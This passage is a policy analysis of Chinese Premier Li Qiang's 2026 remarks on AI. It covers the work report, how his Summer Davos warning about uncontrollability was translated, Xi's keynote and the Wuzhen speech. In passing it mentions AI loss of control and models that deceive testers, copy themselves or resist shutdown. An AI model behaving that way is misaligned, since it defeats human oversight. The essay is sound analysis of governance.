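- expand the AI Plus programme, with faster adoption of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf
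- encourage large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors
- support open-source AI communities
- build very large computing clusters and plan their electricity supply at the same time

He put these promises under the goal of a "smart economy", which appeared in the report for the first time, according to a China Daily article on the World Internet Conference website (2026).

Li gave safety one sentence: "Steps will be taken to improve AI governance." It comes at the end of a paragraph about computing, satellite internet and datasets, and he did not say who would take the steps or when. In the part on employment, he also promised measures to help workers and new businesses adapt to AI. In Shanghai in 2024, he had named employment as one of AI's challenges, so this is one risk he followed up on at home.

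The report has a separate chapter on preventing risk, but it does not mention AI. Li covered unsold housing, local government debt, weak banks, floods, food and drug safety, and online fraud. When he introduced the new five-year plan, he applied the phrase "development and security" to grain, energy, property and debt. Six of the plan's 109 major projects concern security, and all six are about food and energy.

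The AI passages in his two previous reports were shorter. In 2024 Li launched AI Plus and called for more AI research and wider use of AI. In 2025 he promised support for the wide application of large AI models and for products such as AI phones and robots. He made no promise on governance in either passage. The 2026 sentence is therefore a small step towards caution, but the material on growth expanded far more.

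The report gave officials a long list of things to build and almost no instructions about what to prevent. Counting the sentences on each is a crude test, though, because China already had binding rules on generative AI and a premier doesn't need to repeat them every March.

Other leaders were using stronger language by the spring. In April a vice-premier called for tighter regulation so that AI always "remains under the control of humanity", according to the government's website, gov.cn. Most of his reported remarks, however, were about industry and applications.

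### The Summer Davos warning and its translations

Li gave his plainest warning on 24 June 2026, at the opening of Summer Davos in Dalian. It was part of a prepared speech that the government published in full, unlike the "red line" warning of January 2024. In the official English text, *Address by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* (2026), he said that technology had never advanced so fast, "but the risk of uncontrollability is notably rising". He also said that AI had made innovation much more efficient, but that the risks of "losing control and ethical lapses" were mounting, and that "the fallout could be severe" if governance did not keep up.

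The Chinese text, which Xinhua published the same day, is stronger in two places. The table compares it with the Foreign Ministry's translation, Xinhua's English report *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026), and the AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos*.

| Chinese, with a literal translation | Foreign Ministry | Xinhua in English | AFP |
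|---|---|---|---|
| 不可控性也显著上升: uncontrollability has also risen markedly | "the risk of uncontrollability is notably rising" | left out | left out |
| 技术失控: technology out of control | "losing control" | "technological runaway" | "losing control of technology" |
| 很可能导致严重后果: very likely to lead to serious consequences | "the fallout could be severe" | "the consequences could be severe" | "there could be serious consequences" |

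Li said in Chinese that uncontrollability had risen, which the Foreign Ministry's translators rendered as a rising risk. He also said that serious consequences were "very likely" if governance fell behind, but the translators used the weaker "could". The softening may not have been deliberate. AFP, which is not a Chinese government outlet, made the same change, perhaps because its reporters were working from an interpreter's English.

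Li's word, 失控 (*shikong*), means to lose control or go out of control, without specifying who loses control of what. Chinese speakers also use it for cars and crowds. Xinhua's "runaway" suggests a technology that escapes by itself, while "losing control" puts the failure on people. Li could have meant an AI system that its operators can no longer stop, or a whole field that moves faster than governments can follow. The second seems more likely, because he immediately went on to discuss governance that fails to keep up. Both would count as loss of control in the broad sense researchers use.

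AFP's opening line, that the world risks losing control if governments are too slow to regulate, combines two of Li's points. In his text, the danger is already growing because technology is advancing quickly, and slow governance makes a bad outcome likely.

The more frightening examples in the coverage come from the reporters. The Standard's version of the AFP report mentions disruption to jobs, use in conflict, breaches of cyber defences and "the potential creation of new bioweapons" in a background sentence between two references to Li, but none of these is in his speech.

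### Four sentences in a speech about innovation

The warning takes up four sentences near the start of the last part of the speech. Before it, Li described the "explosive growth" of Chinese AI and said that people had downloaded China's open-source models more than 10 billion times. He spent longer on "China shock 2.0", the complaint that Chinese high-tech exports are damaging other economies, and proposed "China opportunity 2.0" as a better name. Chan's (2026) Associated Press report on the speech, *Premier says China's tech advancements an 'opportunity' for the world*, did not mention the warning, which was a fair choice for a business reporter because most of the speech was about trade and innovation.

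Li presented the loss of control as one of two new trends, alongside the growth of "technological walls, barriers and blockades", by which he presumably meant mainly export controls. His answer to both was more cooperation. This is convenient for China, because it makes a government that restricts chip sales look like an obstacle to safety as well as to trade. Washington would reply that keeping the best chips from a rival is itself a way to control the technology, an argument Li did not address.

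To address the risks, Li proposed "better coordination between development and security", which is the old slogan, along with improved rules and more effective regulation. A more serious diagnosis might have led to stricter measures, such as tests that a model must pass before release, but he proposed nothing like that. He also promised to accelerate the large-scale application of new technologies. More effective regulation is the most useful of his proposals, because a country can improve its own regulators without waiting for international agreement, but he did not say what Chinese regulators would do differently.

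### Xi's keynote in July

Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, as Li had done the previous two years. The change gave the subject more weight. Li's statements can also be judged against Xi's speech, since a premier's statements have to fit the leader's.

In the full text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi said that AI must be "always under human control". To ensure this, he called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Governments handle floods and epidemics in much the same way. These measures are more practical than anything Li said in June, although Xi did not say what officials should monitor or what would count as an emergency. An early-warning system for fake news would be very different from one for a model that deceives its developers.

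Near the end of his speech, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The official readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), mentions human control and the monitoring system but omits that sentence. Officials also left Li's red line out of the readout of his speech in 2024. Since they cut a similar line from the readout of Xi's speech, the earlier omission is poor evidence that anyone disapproved of Li's red line.

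Li had warned about losing control three weeks before Xi did, but that does not mean the idea was his. Both speeches probably drew on wording that the leadership had already agreed. Xi's account of how China was improving its laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles is almost the same as the list Li gave his ministers in February.

### The Wuzhen speech in November

Li said more about the dangers of AI in his opening speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026 than in any earlier speech on record. In the full Chinese text, *在2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式上的主旨演讲* (2026), he told about 1,800 people that the internet had reached a crossroads between putting technology first and putting people first. He said technology should extend what people can do and must not make them its appendages.

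Most of the harms he named are familiar from daily life in China. Algorithms that value only efficiency can trap ordinary workers, probably a reference to delivery riders whose apps set their deadlines. Online sellers use data to overcharge loyal customers, and recommendation systems keep people inside narrow bubbles of opinion. On security, he listed:

- cyberattacks and the theft of data
- hallucinations and "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from
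- deepfakes and disinformation

He added that new security risks would spread more widely, be harder to see and have less predictable effects. He said smart power grids and factories need better protection.

The passage on people and machines goes further. Li attributed the most alarming thoughts to others, saying that "many people" feared innovation would run out of control and that there was concern about machines manipulating humans. But he said in his own voice that how to keep technology under human control was a new challenge that needed an urgent response. At Davos in January 2024 he had said only that humans must control the machines, so it was more worrying for a head of government to treat how to do so as an unsolved problem, as he did at Wuzhen.

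He also said that the more innovation speeds up, the more tightly people must grip the reins of safety. In July 2025 he had left open how to balance development and security, and this statement partly answers that question by calling for more caution as innovation speeds up. It matches Xi's description of AI in July as a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Li did not say who would be responsible for safety controls or what would lead them to tighten those controls.

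Before turning to the risks, Li said in the speech that the internet is beginning to learn, decide, act and evolve by itself as more models and agents connect to it, and he welcomed this as a source of progress for civilisation. The red lines that scientists drew up in March 2024 would forbid AI from improving itself without human approval. Li was probably speaking loosely about adaptive software, but he still praised the abilities that make AI hard to control and then warned about losing control, without connecting the two.

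Xinhua's English report, *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026), quotes neither Li's mention of the reins nor his call to prevent technology from escaping control and being abused. It includes his opposition to a "digital iron curtain", which comes from the same short paragraph. Someone who read only the English report would learn that Li objected to other countries' restrictions but miss what he said about control.

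### Which frontier and catastrophic risks appear

Loss of control is the only major frontier risk that Li has clearly named. He mentions it in general terms in two prepared texts from 2026. He has not described a model that copies itself to other computers, deceives its testers or resists being shut down.

Li has not mentioned **AI-aided weapons** in any of his known remarks. At Wuzhen he mentioned cyberattacks, but not the possibility that AI would let unskilled attackers carry them out. Chinese scientists have been much more specific. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin met Western colleagues in London and signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). The signatories warned that groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

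Li does not mention extinction either. He came closest at Wuzhen, where he spoke of a "sense of crisis" over where humanity is heading, but he was talking about machines replacing and manipulating people, not killing them. The "serious consequences" in his June speech could include a catastrophe, or could mean a financial crash or a wave of fraud.

Li does not mention model testing in his known speeches, although the action plan issued at the 2025 Shanghai conference called for it. This is the most surprising gap, because testing is uncontroversial, Chinese laboratories already do it, and he could have endorsed it without conceding anything to the United States.

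Li has described limits on AI development only through the metaphors of a red line and reins. He has not proposed a pause, a cap on computing power or a level of ability at which developers must stop.

Li's public position therefore includes one frontier risk, loss of control, but not catastrophic risk, at least by name. He may have reasons other than disbelief for leaving it out. If a premier said AI could help terrorists make a virus, people would ask why his government encourages companies to give powerful models away.

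### Growing concern or diplomatic phrasing

Some readers take the 2026 wording as a sign that Chinese leaders are becoming more worried. Chen Lihao (2026), a columnist for Caixin, argued that Li had raised "technology for good" from a matter of business ethics to one of global governance, and read this as a serious response to the spread of AI agents. His evidence is mainly the slogan, and he mostly discusses the benefits of technology, so his column better supports the claim that the message was serious than the claim that leaders were alarmed. The June and November texts also fit Matt Sheehan's earlier view that the Chinese idea of "AI safety" was widening, though neither text mentions human survival.

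The opposite reading is that Li was using the language of safety to make an economic case. An unsigned commentary, *Premier Li Qiang denied PRC export competitiveness comes from subsidies*, treats the June speech as a rebuttal of Western complaints about Chinese overcapacity and notes that China cultivates Summer Davos as a stage for such messages. The speech's balance between economics and safety supports this reading, as does the complaint about the overuse of national security that followed both Xi's remarks on control in July and Li's in November. The China Media Project's caution about "imagined convergence" also applies to the term "loss of control".

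The diplomatic reading explains where Li put the warning better than it explains the wording. The strongest version is in Chinese, though it ought to be in English if he was performing for foreigners. Li also named no danger in 2023, but by 2026 he was warning of lost control in texts that the government published in full. That change is hard to dismiss. It looks like real concern, though probably moderate, and it has required little of the government so far.

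Li's message to officials at home is the weakest point in the case that his concern about AI is growing. His instructions to ministers and legislators in February and March contain nothing like the June warning, though they came first, and he may have become more worried in between. The next Government Work Report, due in March 2027, will be a better test than another speech to an international audience. If AI appears in the chapter on preventing risk, with a ministry responsible for testing the most capable models, officials will have been told to act on what Li said in Dalian.
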